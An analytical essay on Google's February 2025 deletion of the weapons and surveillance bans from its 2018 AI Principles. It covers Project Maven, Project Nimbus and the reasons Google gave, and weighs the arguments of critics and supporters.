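# Google's 2025 removal of the weapons and surveillance pledge from its AI Principles

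## What did Google promise in 2018, and how far did the promise bind it?

In June 2018, Google issued its AI Principles, a public statement of the rules that guide its work on artificial intelligence, after thousands of employees had protested against a contract with the Pentagon. Under the heading "AI applications we will not pursue", it pledged not to build four kinds of application, including weapons and certain kinds of surveillance. On 4 February 2025, Google rewrote the principles and deleted that list. Demis Hassabis, who runs the company's AI lab Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, explained the rewrite in a blog post, citing global competition and the need for democracies to lead in AI. The deleted pledge had ruled out much less than all military work, which limits how much Google gave up by removing it.

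### Project Maven and the staff letter

The pledge grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. The military had 1,100 drones and far more video than its analysts could easily use. The Intercept (2018) reported that it wanted machine learning to help them interpret the images and better target strikes on the Islamic State. Google won its part of the work in September 2017 through ECS Federal, a Virginia contractor, and the public learned of it only the following March. Executives played down the contract as a $9 million job, but the company expected it to grow to $250 million a year.

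Employees wrote to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, that "Google should not be in the business of war". The New York Times reported more than 3,100 signatures in April 2018, and Gizmodo (2018) reported nearly 4,000 in May. The signatories wanted Google to cancel Maven and to publish and enforce a policy that "neither Google nor its contractors will ever build warfare technology" (quoted in Fortune, 2018). About a dozen employees resigned. Google answered that the software only flagged images for human review and was meant to save lives and spare people tedious work.

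On 1 June Diane Greene, then head of Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract. Work would continue until it ran out in March 2019. According to The Intercept's sources, Google made no commitment to turn down other military AI contracts.

### The four bans and their qualifiers

Pichai published the principles six days later, in a post on Google's company blog, and described them as "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". Seven objectives came first, such as avoiding unfair bias and testing for safety. Then came four areas in which Google would not "design or deploy" AI:

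- technologies "that cause or are likely to cause overall harm", though where the risk of harm was material Google would still proceed if it believed that "the benefits substantially outweigh the risks", and would add safety constraints;
- weapons and any other technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or to "directly facilitate" their injury;
- tools for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", whether they collect the information or make use of it;
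- anything with a purpose that "contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

The ban on overall harm was in effect a balancing test, because a project could go ahead if Google itself judged that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. Pichai had already set almost the same test in the first of the seven objectives, so the ban added little.

The weapons ban was firmer, but it depended on a technology's principal purpose. It clearly covered missile guidance software, but it did not cover a database or a general-purpose model (an AI model, such as Google's Gemini, that serves many uses rather than one customer's task), even if an army bought it. The words "or implementation" could have extended the ban to an ordinary tool that a customer used mainly to injure people, but Google would have had to know about that use to apply them. The word "directly"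 narrowed the ban, since it left room for support further removed from the violence, such as logistics or maintenance.

On the day of the announcement, Kelleher (2018) noted in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* that it was unclear which weapons the phrase "principal purpose" covered. Even Maven could be read as falling inside or outside the pledge. Software that picks out objects in drone video may help someone choose a target, which looks like directly facilitating injury, but it is also image analysis for a human reviewer, as Google described it.

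Google ruled out only surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, and it named no treaty or standard that defined a violation. Kelleher pointed out that the United States was rewriting many international norms at the time. Surveillance that enough governments practised openly could therefore be allowed. The ban concerning international law and human rights applied only to a technology's purpose, so a tool that Google sold for a lawful purpose stayed outside the ban even if the buyer later used it unlawfully.

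Elsewhere in the post, Pichai listed factors for judging likely uses, including scale and whether Google was "providing general-purpose tools, integrating tools for customers, or developing custom solutions". He did not say how much each factor counted, but the distinction implies that Google would hold itself more responsible for custom work than for a product it sold to everyone. Pichai promised only to "work to limit" harmful applications, a softer phrase than Google had used in earlier guidelines. According to Kelleher, Google reportedly explained that it could not control every use of its technology.

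The post also promised that Google would "continue our work with governments and the military in many other areas". Pichai named cybersecurity, training, military recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue, and said the company would "actively look for more ways" to help. The employees had asked Google never to build warfare technology, but Google agreed only to a limit on weapons and publicly committed to keeping the Pentagon as a customer.

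Google also presented the list as open to change. Pichai wrote of a "willingness to adapt our approach as we learn over time", and a later web version of Google's *AI Principles* follows the four bans with the sentence "As our experience in this space deepens, this list may evolve." Pichai's post named no outside body that could hold the company to the list.

### DeepMind's two separate promises

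DeepMind, the London lab that Google bought in 2014, had made its own commitments, which later accounts often confuse with the AI Principles. One was a condition of the sale. Alex Turner, a research scientist at the lab until June 2026, quotes Hassabis as saying that the agreement barred any use of DeepMind technology "for military or intelligence purposes" (*I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner, 2026). TIME described the same promise in 2024 as covering military and surveillance uses. When Perrigo asked about this term, Hassabis denied having compromised but did not dispute that the term had existed (*Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, Perrigo, 2025).

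This condition was much broader than the 2018 pledge, because it depended on who used the technology and had no "principal purpose" qualifier. It did not last, and the AI Principles replaced it with a narrower restriction. DeepMind's leaders had hoped an independent ethics board would govern the uses of their work, but according to TIME the board met only once, and the Principles soon took its place. In 2021 the lab's leaders tried and failed to win more autonomy, and in 2023 DeepMind merged with Google Brain, the company's other AI team. Meanwhile, Google bundled DeepMind technology into its cloud software and sold it to governments and militaries.

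The other promise concerned lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. In July 2018 the Future of Life Institute (2018), a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, announced a public pledge to "neither participate in nor support" the development, manufacture, trade or use of such weapons. More than 160 companies and organisations, including Google DeepMind, had signed it, as had 2,400 individuals, including Hassabis. The World Economic Forum's *These tech leaders have signed a pledge against killer robots* (2018) also listed Jeff Dean as a signatory. He was then head of research at Google's AI division and is now the company's chief scientist.

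That promise covers only one class of weapon, but "support" is broader than "design or deploy" and could plausibly include selling a model to someone else who builds the weapon. The promise is in a separate document, so Google's 2025 rewrite of the AI Principles did not cancel it. Turner argues that both the rewrite and the Pentagon contract Google signed in 2026 appear to violate the promise.

### The pledge in practice

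Google set up two internal teams to review projects against the principles. Former reviewers later told WIRED that they had faced pressure from above. In The Washington Post's *Google helped Israeli military contractor with AI, whistleblower alleges* (2026), a former employee who has since accused the company of breaking its own rules said the review process was "robust" in general, but "when it came to Israel and Gaza, the opposite was true". These personal recollections don't establish how often a review stopped a deal. Google's report on the first year, *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* (2019), mentions that more than 10,000 employees had taken training on unfair bias in machine learning, but this concerns one of the seven objectives and reveals little about the four bans.

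The best-known case in which Google cited the principles against a deal came within months, in October 2018, when it dropped out of the bidding for the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure contract (JEDI), a $10 billion Pentagon cloud project that could run for a decade. A spokesperson said the company "couldn't be assured that it would align with our AI Principles" and that parts of the contract were beyond its existing government certifications, according to Fox Business's *Google pulls out of race for billion dollar Pentagon defense contract*. Google added that it would have bid for portions of JEDI had the Pentagon allowed several vendors, according to Android Central's *Google withdraws its bid for Pentagon's $10 billion cloud contract*. So the principles may have played a part, but the missing certifications were an obstacle by themselves, and Google was willing to supply part of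 a military cloud.

Project Nimbus further tested the pledge's wording. Under this $1.2 billion contract from 2021, Google and Amazon supply cloud services to the Israeli government. Google maintains that Nimbus is not aimed at "highly sensitive, classified, or military workloads" that involve weapons or intelligence. It also says that the Israeli ministries agree to its terms of service and its Acceptable Use Policy, the contract terms that restrict how customers may use Google Cloud.

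Internal files weaken that defence considerably. *Google Worried It Couldn't Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (The Intercept, 2025) quotes an assessment from early 2021 in which Google staff wrote that the company would have "very limited visibility" into how Israel used the software. Google could not restrict which services and information the government, including the defence ministry and the security agency, moved to the cloud. Customers could use the services for any purpose that did not violate the law applying to them. Google expected unclassified work from both the ministry and the agency. Classified work would go through a separate contract, code-named Natrolite, and Google did not respond when The Intercept asked about its part in it. The statement that Nimbus is not directed at classified workloads can therefore be true while the military is a customer.

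Business for Social Responsibility, a consultancy Google hired to vet the deal, advised the company to withhold machine learning and AI from the Israeli military. The Intercept reported in 2022 that Google had made its full set of cloud AI tools available to Israeli state customers, including the defence ministry.

The Acceptable Use Policy looks like a weak safeguard too. It forbids customers to use Google's products for "violence that can cause death, serious harm, or injury", but Google workers told TIME that the company has limited insight into what government customers do. In a second internal report, staff saw a "relatively low risk" that Israel would break the policy, reasoning that a government "should not be posting harmful content itself". They seem to have been thinking of illegal content and computer viruses rather than the conduct of a war. Where Google's terms conflicted with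 the government's requirements, the reading most favourable to the customer would prevail. When reporters asked whether Google could ever end the service, a lawyer at the Israeli finance ministry replied that under the tender "the answer is no".

None of this establishes that Google broke the pledge. The 2018 wording allowed it to sell a cloud platform to an army, because the principal purpose of such a platform is not to injure people. But the weapons ban also covered how a technology was implemented, and Google had signed a contract that would make it hard to find out how the customer used its services. Microsoft's experience suggests that a supplier to the same ministry can sometimes act against misuse. In September 2025, after a report in the Guardian and an internal inquiry, Microsoft cut off a unit of the Israeli defence ministry from some cloud services, citing terms that bar mass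 surveillance of civilians. Its contract may have left it freer to do so than Google's.

Some of Google's staff read the pledge more strictly than its text allows. In May 2024 nearly 200 people at DeepMind, about 5% of the lab, signed a letter arguing that any involvement with the military or with weapon makers went against the AI Principles, although Pichai's post had explicitly promised military work. They had a stronger point about Google's statement on Nimbus, which did not deny that Google's technology enabled violence or unlawful surveillance. Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, replied at a staff meeting in June that DeepMind would not design or deploy AI applications for weaponry or mass surveillance, and that Google's terms bound its cloud customers. Her answer closely followed the pledge's wording about what Google itself would design or deploy, and left customers'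 conduct to a policy, though Google had little means of checking that they complied.

The most specific accusation that Google broke the pledge while it was in force concerns a support request from July 2024. A former employee made the accusation in a confidential complaint to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in August 2025, and The Washington Post made the complaint public in February 2026. According to internal documents in the complaint, someone with an Israel Defense Forces email address asked Google's cloud division for help making Gemini more reliable at identifying drones, armoured vehicles and soldiers in aerial video. Google staff made suggestions and ran internal tests. After several messages, the customer reported that the problem had resolved itself.

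The rest is allegation. The name on the request matches that of a publicly listed employee of CloudEx, an Israeli technology firm that the complainant alleges is a contractor for the Israeli military. The complainant also links the footage to operations in Gaza but cites no specific evidence. The complainant argues that Google misled investors by including the AI Principles in federal filings and then acting against them. Neither CloudEx nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper. The SEC declined to comment, and a complaint does not automatically lead to an investigation.

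Google denies any violation. A spokesperson said that staff had "answered a general use question" with standard help-desk information, and that the account spent less than a couple of hundred dollars a month on AI products, "which makes any meaningful usage of AI impossible". It is doubtful that such low spending rules out meaningful use. The Washington Post noted that Google's video intelligence service tracks objects free for the first 1,000 minutes and then charges 15 cents a minute. $200 would therefore buy about 22 hours of footage beyond the free allowance, though Gemini's prices may differ.

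The reply also shifts the test to scale and general-purpose tools, which Pichai had named among the factors for judging uses in general. The bans on weapons and surveillance had no minimum scale. As with Maven, whether the help fell under the weapons ban depends on what the customer did with the video, and the documents that The Washington Post described do not establish that.

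## What did Google change in February 2025, and do its reasons hold up?

Google replaced the seven objectives and four bans with three tenets: "bold innovation", "responsible development and deployment" and "collaborative progress". Much of the old wording survived, including the balancing test of benefits against risks. The main loss is that Google no longer names any use of AI that it will refuse regardless of the benefits. Its reasons make a fair case for more national security work, and perhaps for a looser weapons ban, but they don't explain why it needed to drop all four bans.

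### What became of the old clauses

Most of the 2018 objectives have a counterpart in the 2025 AI Principles. In 2018 Google promised to avoid unfair bias, test for safety and keep its AI under "appropriate human direction and control". It now promises "rigorous design, testing, monitoring, and safeguards" against harmful outcomes and unfair bias, along with "appropriate human oversight". ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' policies, found this wording still in place in September 2026. Google moved the objective on scientific excellence to a bullet under bold innovation and added "rapid iteration" alongside the scientific method and open inquiry.

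The bans fared worse:

| Ban in 2018 | Replacement in 2025 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Technologies likely to cause overall harm, subject to the balancing test | The balancing test, as the first bullet under "bold innovation" | Little change |
| Weapons and other technologies whose principal purpose or implementation is to injure people or directly facilitate injury | None | Google can weigh a weapons project like any other |
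| Surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms | None | Only the general commitment to human rights remains |
| Technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights | Oversight and due diligence "to align with" those principles | A ban became an aim |

The balancing test is almost word for word the one Google set in 2018. Google dropped the slightly stricter version in the ban on overall harm, which used the words "only where" and required safety constraints, and now uses the test to illustrate what it means by bold innovation. This probably matters little in practice, because Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025), published with the rewrite, describes the test as "core" to the principles.

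The distinction between bespoke and general-purpose work is also old. In 2018 it was one of Google's four factors for judging a technology's likely uses. In *Responsible AI*, Google's blog post of 4 February, Hassabis and Manyika repeat it and promise to consider whether a job needs "bespoke research and development" or relies on widely available technology. They don't mention another of the four factors, a technology's primary purpose and likely use, which was close to the test in the weapons ban.

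The new commitment on international law is in one respect broader than the ban it replaced. The ban concerned only a technology's purpose, whereas oversight and due diligence can extend to what a customer does with it. But Google promises only "appropriate" measures, and says they should align with "user goals" as well as the law. A military customer's goals may include killing people. In the blog post, Hassabis and Manyika write more firmly that Google's work will "stay consistent with" international law and human rights. Even that commitment is not a substitute for the weapons ban, because the law of war allows armies to attack enemy fighters. It would exclude weapons that are unlawful in themselves, and probably some mass surveillance, since human rights law protects privacy.

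Google also kept its rules for customers. Its Acceptable Use Policy still forbids violent uses of its cloud services, and Hassabis and Manyika cite terms of use that prohibit illegal activity. But these rules would not stop Google itself from building a weapon.

### One request under both texts

Suppose an army asks Google to adapt an image model to find vehicles and people in drone video, much as the Pentagon did in Project Maven.

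Under the 2018 text, Google's reviewers would have had to ask what the army wanted the software for. They could have approved it for finding flood survivors, since Pichai had named search and rescue as work Google would continue. If the army wanted to pick targets for air strikes, the software would probably have come under the weapons ban, because it would directly facilitate injury. In that case, the reviewers should have refused, even if they believed better identification would spare civilians. If the army had asked only for help with "image analysis", they would have faced the same ambiguity as with Maven. If the drones were following civilians, the reviewers would also have had to decide whether the surveillance violated accepted norms.

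Under the 2025 text, the reviewers can weigh every version of the request. The flood rescue version passes easily. For the targeting software, they might count fewer mistaken strikes and the safety of an ally's soldiers as benefits. The risks would include that the software could misidentify civilians, or that the army might later connect it to a weapon that fires without human approval. The reviewers would also note that the work is custom and check that it is consistent with international law. They could still reject the project, but their decision would rest on their own estimate of its benefits and risks, and other executives could judge the next project differently.

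If the army uploaded its footage to the standard version of Gemini, the result would be much the same under the 2018 and 2025 principles, because the 2018 bans did not clearly cover general-purpose models. The deletion therefore matters most for custom work with an openly lethal purpose.

Google's own people apply the new test. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes expert reviews of applications, a forum at DeepMind that approves model releases, and a council of senior managers and board members of Google's parent company, Alphabet, that advises on more advanced AI. Hassabis has said he is "very comfortable" that Google has the right committees and senior people to think through difficult trade-offs. He may be right, but the quality of the decisions now depends much more on these committees and people than it did when Google ruled out some projects.

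### How Google disclosed the change

Google added a note to its 2018 post directing readers to the updated principles. The explanation was in the blog post, whose full title was "Responsible AI: Our 2024 report and ongoing work". Hassabis and Manyika first discussed Google's annual report on responsible AI, then its Frontier Safety Framework, a set of protocols for severe risks from its most capable models, and finally the AI Principles. They introduced the three tenets but never mentioned the four bans. Someone who read the post without looking up the old text would not have learned that Google had dropped a promise about weapons.

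When the news agency AFP asked about the change, a spokesperson referred it to the same post, according to Fortune (2025). Two weeks later, three US senators, Edward Markey, Jeffrey Merkley and Peter Welch, wrote to Pichai to complain that the post "made no reference to the removal". In the letter, which Markey's office (2025) published, they asked Google to explain by 7 March why it had removed the limits on weapons and surveillance in particular. Their question was reasonable, because the post gives reasons for updating the principles in general but none for deleting any specific ban.

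The timing also raised suspicion. Google published the new principles about two weeks after Pichai attended Donald Trump's second inauguration. Google has said that it was working on the changes long before Trump returned to office. That is plausible, since the post accompanied a yearly Google report and several competitors had relaxed their own military rules during 2024. But Google could have started the revision earlier and still decided what to cut, or when to publish, with the new administration in mind. The timing is weak evidence either way without dated drafts to show whether Google had already removed the weapons ban before the November 2024 election.

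Google's official explanation has since become vaguer. In her foreword to the 2026 progress report, Laurie Richardson, Google's vice president for trust and safety, writes that the company updated the principles to reflect its "latest understanding of the opportunities and risks presented by this platform shift". Her foreword to the 2025 edition was similar, citing the spread of AI and new governance frameworks. Neither foreword includes the geopolitical argument that Hassabis and Manyika made.

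### The argument of the blog post

Hassabis and Manyika's case runs in five steps:

1. AI has become a general-purpose technology, which billions of people use and countless organisations build on.
2. Governments and standards bodies, such as the G7 and the International Organization for Standardization, have published common frameworks for developing it safely.
3. Countries are competing for leadership in AI in an "increasingly complex geopolitical landscape".
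4. Democracies should lead, guided by freedom, equality and respect for human rights.
5. Companies, governments and organisations that share these values should work together on AI that protects people, promotes growth and "supports national security".

Hassabis added to this argument a few days later at the AI Action Summit in Paris. He was then DeepMind's chief executive, but has since stepped down to become its chairman (Axios, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, 2026). He told Axios that large language models were no longer in the hands of a few companies and that much of the technology was now "commoditized" (*Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI*). He also said that Western democratic values were under threat and that Google was "duty bound" to help where it was uniquely suited to do so, such as in defending against AI-enabled cyber and biological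 attacks.

AI is now a general-purpose technology, which makes the pledge's "principal purpose" qualifier a bigger weakness than it was in 2018. But that weakness made the pledge too loose, which is no reason to delete it. Google could have addressed this by keeping the ban on custom weapons and adding rules on how customers use general-purpose models.

Common standards could replace some of the seven objectives, since a detailed framework for testing and bias is more useful than a one-line promise. But they are a poor substitute for the bans. Google bases its progress report on the Risk Management Framework of NIST, the US standards agency, which sets out how to govern, map, measure and manage the risks of an AI system. The framework is voluntary, and an arms maker could follow all four steps because it doesn't cover whether a company should make weapons.

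Competition is also real, but Hassabis himself has described its dangers. In Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025), he warned that the more AI development becomes a race, the harder it is to keep the technology safe, and that rules work only when most nations agree to them. These remarks can support either dropping the pledge or keeping it. If few others hold back, one company's pledge does little to slow the race, and the company gives up more by keeping it. But when a large company drops its pledge, the others have one more reason not to hold back.

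Some of this competition was between American companies. In January 2024 OpenAI removed a blanket ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy, and that November Meta opened its Llama models to US defence agencies and their contractors. The article *Google Joins AI Peers In Military Work* treats the rewrite as Google following its rivals. Their moves explain why Google might have felt at a disadvantage, but they weaken the claim that democracies needed Google to change. If the Pentagon could already buy capable models elsewhere, the pledge was doing more to limit Google's business than to threaten the United States' lead in AI.

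Hassabis's point about commoditised models has the same difficulty. In an April 2025 interview with Perrigo for TIME, he named DeepSeek and Llama, two families of models that anyone can download, and noted that the whole world could use such models for anything. If so, selling a similar model to an army does little additional harm, but it also gives the army little it could not get elsewhere. Google's unique contribution is its bespoke work. Hassabis said Google planned to concentrate that work on areas such as cyber defence and biosecurity, where he saw "a moral duty" to help. But the 2018 pledge allowed both, and Pichai had named cybersecurity explicitly.

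### Did the argument require dropping every ban?

The view that democracies should lead in AI is a value judgement that many of Google's critics would accept. Whether it justifies the deletion depends on which ban is being considered.

The case for the change is strongest for weapons. A democracy under attack needs weapons that injure enemy soldiers as well as cyber defence and logistics. The 2018 ban made no exception for wars of self-defence, so someone who believes Google should help democracies defend themselves could reasonably want it narrowed.

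The argument gives much weaker support for dropping the surveillance pledge. The old text excluded only surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, and Hassabis and Manyika want democracies to lead because they respect human rights. A government that respects human rights should rarely need such surveillance. There is also no obvious democratic reason to replace the ban on purposes that contravene international law with a looser aim. Removing the ban on technologies likely to cause overall harm hardly matters here, since Google still commits to weighing benefits against risks.

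The change also goes further than Google's argument for it supports. Hassabis and Manyika wrote about cooperation among companies and governments that share democratic values, but none of the three tenets limits Google's customers to democracies. Google could have written an exception for defence work with democratic governments and left the bans in place for everyone else.

Alex Turner, a former DeepMind researcher, calls Hassabis's appeal to democratic values a false dichotomy. Turner assumes, for the sake of argument, that the United States would lose to authoritarian rivals without autonomous weapons. He argues that even this would not mean Google should give the Pentagon whatever it demands. Google could help the democratic side by supporting some uses and refusing those it considers unethical.

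The best answer to Turner is that a supplier may not get to choose. A government can insist on using what it buys for any lawful purpose, and buy from another company if the first refuses. The company that refuses then loses its influence over how the military uses AI, and the military may end up with a worse or less careful supplier. It is also arguably undemocratic to let executives veto choices that elected governments and courts have accepted as lawful. Finally, a fixed list can be wrong for cases that nobody foresaw.

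These are serious points, but they mostly concern the terms on which Google sells a general-purpose model. They are a much weaker defence of removing the limits on Google's own custom work. A company that declines to build a targeting system doesn't veto a government's decision to have one, because the government can hire someone else. The worry about unforeseen cases supports an exception or a narrower rule, and Google had said from the start that its list might evolve. Turner's reply therefore succeeds as an argument against deleting the whole list, but it is less conclusive on whether Google could have kept the weapons ban in its original form.

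In the February interview, Hassabis repeated that he didn't think the world should have lethal autonomous weapons, but added that some countries were building them and "that's just a reality". Google could have replaced its general weapons ban with a narrower ban on these weapons. This would have left it free to work on most defence projects and made its AI chief's stated view company policy. If the fact that other countries are building these weapons is a reason not to adopt the narrower ban, then Hassabis's opposition is a hope about what governments will agree on and doesn't limit Google.

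### Has anything changed?

Hassabis has twice played down the rewrite. In February, he told Axios, "Our values and our intent has not changed." In April, when Perrigo asked about DeepMind's old condition against military use, Hassabis replied, "Nothing's changed about our principles." He said the fundamental thing had always been that the benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm, and that respect for international law and human rights was "all still in there".

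This is true if Google's principles are its values and the general method it uses to make decisions, since both texts contain the balancing test and refer to international law. The same values can lead to different decisions when circumstances change, and Hassabis had just told Perrigo that the world had become "a much more dangerous place". On this view, Google cared about the same things in 2025 as in 2018 but concluded that its bans no longer served them.

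If "our principles" means the document called the AI Principles, the statement is false. Google deleted four bans from that document, and Hassabis had co-signed the post announcing the update. In the same answer to Perrigo, he said "we've updated things recently" to take account of geopolitical uncertainty. He was also wrong that the balancing test had always been fundamental to every decision, because the weapons ban had applied however large the benefits were.

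Turner argues that if Hassabis announced changes to the principles, he can't be right that nothing about them changed. Strictly speaking, this goes too far, because Hassabis may have used "principles" in two senses. But an ordinary reader of the TIME interview would take his claim to mean that Google's published commitments were intact. The February remark about values and intent is easier to defend because it doesn't refer to the document. Some of the coverage overstated the change. Axios said the deleted section "prohibited military use", although Google had promised in 2018 to keep working with the military.

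Turner also argues that a balancing test isn't a principle at all, because a principle is something people commit to in advance so that they can't talk themselves out of it later when the benefits look large. That is a narrow definition, and a rule that demands "substantially" greater benefits can still lead a company to refuse work. But such a rule is far harder for anyone else to enforce. If Google had built a missile guidance system in 2019, an employee who learned of it could have pointed to the pledge it broke. To show that Google has broken the balancing test, the employee would need to know how Google had estimated the benefits and risks, and prove that the estimate was unreasonable.

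## Who objected to the removal, who welcomed it, and how strong are their arguments?

Former employees, a staff union and human rights groups condemned the removal within days, and three US senators followed. Supporters replied that democracies have a right to defend themselves, and that military AI will be no safer if Google stays out of it. The critics' strongest objection is that Google no longer names anything it will refuse to build. They weaken their case when they describe the pledge as a ban on all military AI or all surveillance, which it was not.

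### Staff work undone, and AI that kills

Margaret Mitchell, who used to co-lead Google's ethical AI team, told Bloomberg that the removal erased the work of many ethicists and activists at Google. Worse, she said, Google would "probably now work on deploying technology directly that can kill people" (full statement in Common Dreams). Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, also criticised the change, according to Turner's *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026).

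Mitchell is largely right about the staff's work. The weapons ban was the closest Google came to meeting the Maven protesters' demands, and nothing replaced it. The rest of her statement is a prediction, since the new principles allow Google to build lethal technology but don't commit it to doing so. How much more likely such work has become depends on what armies offer and what Google's managers will accept.

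The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson warned in *Google has made a dangerous U-turn on military artificial intelligence* that automated systems might respond to each other at machine speed, leaving no time for diplomacy, and that leaders might go to war more readily if they believed automated combat was clean. Olson's deepest worry is that AI can change who, or what, decides to take a life. These are good reasons to ban lethal autonomous weapons, but weaker reasons to restore the 2018 pledge, which also covered weapons that a soldier aims and fires.

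### No say for staff or the public

In comments to WIRED, Parul Koul, a Google software engineer and president of the Alphabet Workers Union, objected that the company had dropped its commitment "without input from its employees or the broader public". The change came with little public warning. Tiku and De Vynck (2025) report in *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* that the four bans were still on Google's website on 30 January, five days before the rewrite.

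Google's employees had a stronger claim to be heard on the removal than employees usually have over company policy, because Google had made the pledge during a dispute with them. Google could answer that setting policy is the executives' job, as it was in 2018. Its employees also don't speak for the public, since most of the soldiers and civilians whom a weapons policy affects don't work there, and a company can reach the right decision without consulting anyone.

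In a letter to Pichai that Senator Markey's office published, senators asked whether Google would commit to consulting workers, experts and affected communities about any AI development that conflicts with the 2018 principles. This remedy is modest because Google would keep the final decision, but critics could object before the company signed a contract.

### A human rights commitment without a test

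Google now promises oversight and due diligence "to align with" widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Human Rights Watch's *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons* objects that Google doesn't explain how it will do this. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) describes the new reference to human rights as "almost meaningless" and calls on Google to justify the change and set out its safeguards in detail.

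Much of the vagueness dates from the 2018 ban, which referred to the same "widely accepted principles" and gave no test for deciding when a technology's purpose contravened them. If a reviewer decided that it did, the ban required Google to drop the project, whereas the new wording would allow Google to add more oversight and carry on. Detailed safeguards could fix this better than the old sentence did, provided that Google said in advance which findings would stop a project.

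Human Rights Watch also makes the practical point that workers could at least cite the old principles when they opposed a project. DeepMind staff did so in their letter of May 2024. Google responded by telling Hale, in *Google DeepMind workers protest over US military and defense contracts*, that it complied with its AI Principles in both developing AI and making it available to customers. The staff did not get what they wanted, but they had a published standard that Google felt it had to say it met. They can still cite the commitment to human rights, but they can no longer show that a project violates the principles just by showing that it is a weapon.

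### Voluntary rules and binding law

For several groups, the removal proved that companies shouldn't be writing these rules at all. Human Rights Watch argues that if Google can suddenly abandon its own red lines, voluntary guidelines are no substitute for enforceable law. The groups differ in what they ask for:

- Matt Mahmoudi, a researcher at Amnesty International, wants Google to reverse the change and commit to not developing or selling systems that could enable serious human rights violations. In Amnesty International's *Google's Shameful Decision to Reverse its Ban on AI for Weapons* (2025), he also calls on states to pass binding rules on the use of AI.
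- Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons, wants international legal frameworks for AI in weapons, and offers to support tech workers who resist Google's change. It had asked Google in 2019 to promise never to work on fully autonomous weapons.
- Olson proposes mandatory human oversight of all military AI, a ban on weapons that select targets without human approval, and an international inspectorate that could impose sanctions.

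Their main point is sound, because Google needed nobody's consent to delete the pledge and a law would bind its competitors too. But legislation also has gaps. The EU's AI Act bans most live facial recognition in public places but excludes military uses, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights notes. The governments that would have to write rules for military AI also buy it.

Even a good law would probably forbid less than Google's old weapons pledge did. For example, a treaty on autonomous weapons could still allow Google to build targeting software for a human operator. It therefore makes sense for Amnesty to ask for both a law and a restored pledge, although Google could delete a pledge it restored under pressure as easily as it deleted the last one.

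### Did Google ever mean it?

Timnit Gebru, who led the ethical AI team with Mitchell, doubts that Google was ever really committed to its principles. Human Rights Watch says it is unclear how far Google followed them. William Fitzgerald, a former member of Google's policy team who helped organise the Maven protests, told Olson that the company had been under intense pressure for years to pick up military contracts. He recalled that a senior Pentagon official visited Google's cloud headquarters in 2017, while staff there were building infrastructure for top-secret work. He regards the decision not to renew Maven as "an anomaly in Silicon Valley's trajectory".

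Gebru's scepticism about the pledge conflicts with Mitchell's warning, which assumes that the pledge had been restraining Google. If it never did, deleting it can't have opened the way to AI that kills, and the removal matters less.

Gebru and Mitchell may each be right about a different kind of work. Project Nimbus supports Gebru, because Google sold cloud services to a government whose use of them it could barely see. But the best-documented accusations from the years of the pledge concern cloud services and one support request about drone footage, not a weapon that Google designed. The ban may have kept Google from building one, or Google may never have wanted that business. Its withdrawal from the JEDI bidding is slight evidence that the principles had some effect, so Mitchell's concern is still serious for custom weapons.

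### Where both sides overstate the old text

Google's surveillance pledge covered only surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty both describe it too broadly. Human Rights Watch writes that Google had promised not to develop AI whose primary purpose is surveillance, and Amnesty refers to a ban on AI for "weapons and surveillance". *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), by the privacy group EPIC, is more accurate and refers to "certain surveillance systems". Pichai had promised in 2018 that Google would keep working with the military, but *Thou shalt not kill, unless thou art an autonomous AI killing machine* (2025), by former Google employee Peter Fleischer, implies that the company has only "now" become free to develop AI for armies.

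Some accounts treat two separate bans as one. *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) describes weapons as an example of technologies likely to cause overall harm, but weapons had their own ban, and only the ban on overall harm contained the balancing test. If weapons had come under the overall-harm ban, the 2025 rewrite would have changed little.

Supporters make similar mistakes. According to *Google Joins AI Peers In Military Work*, the old commitments limited Google to non-lethal military uses such as communications, logistics and medicine, and kept it out of military AI development. Neither claim is quite right. The pledge left room for general-purpose tools that an army might use in combat, and Google sold AI services to Israel's defence ministry while the pledge was in force.

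These errors help Google. If critics accuse it of abandoning a ban on military work, it can truthfully reply that it never had one, without explaining why it dropped its narrower pledge on weapons and surveillance.

### The case for the change

The same article, from The Batch (2025), makes the moral case for the change. The Batch is the newsletter of DeepLearning.AI, an education company founded by the AI researcher Andrew Ng. The article argues that democracies have a right to defend themselves and that people who live in them have a responsibility to support the fellow citizens who risk their lives to protect them. It adds that AI is already changing military strategy and that "refusing to engage with it doesn't make the risks go away". While Google held back, defence contractors such as Anduril, Northrop Grumman and Palantir stepped in, as did rival AI companies.

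The strongest version of this case is that refusing military work could distance Google's engineers from the killing but leave other people less safe. Suppose Google could build software that is better than its competitors' at telling an ambulance from an armoured truck. If it declines, the army will keep fighting and buy a worse system, putting both its own soldiers and the civilians near the target in more danger.

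One reply is that refusing to take part in something can be right even if it happens anyway. The Maven protesters did not want Google to be in the business of war, and that view doesn't depend on showing that Google's absence makes wars less deadly. Supporters of the removal will find this self-indulgent if soldiers die as a result. I doubt evidence could settle this disagreement, because the two sides differ over how much responsibility a supplier bears for what its customer does.

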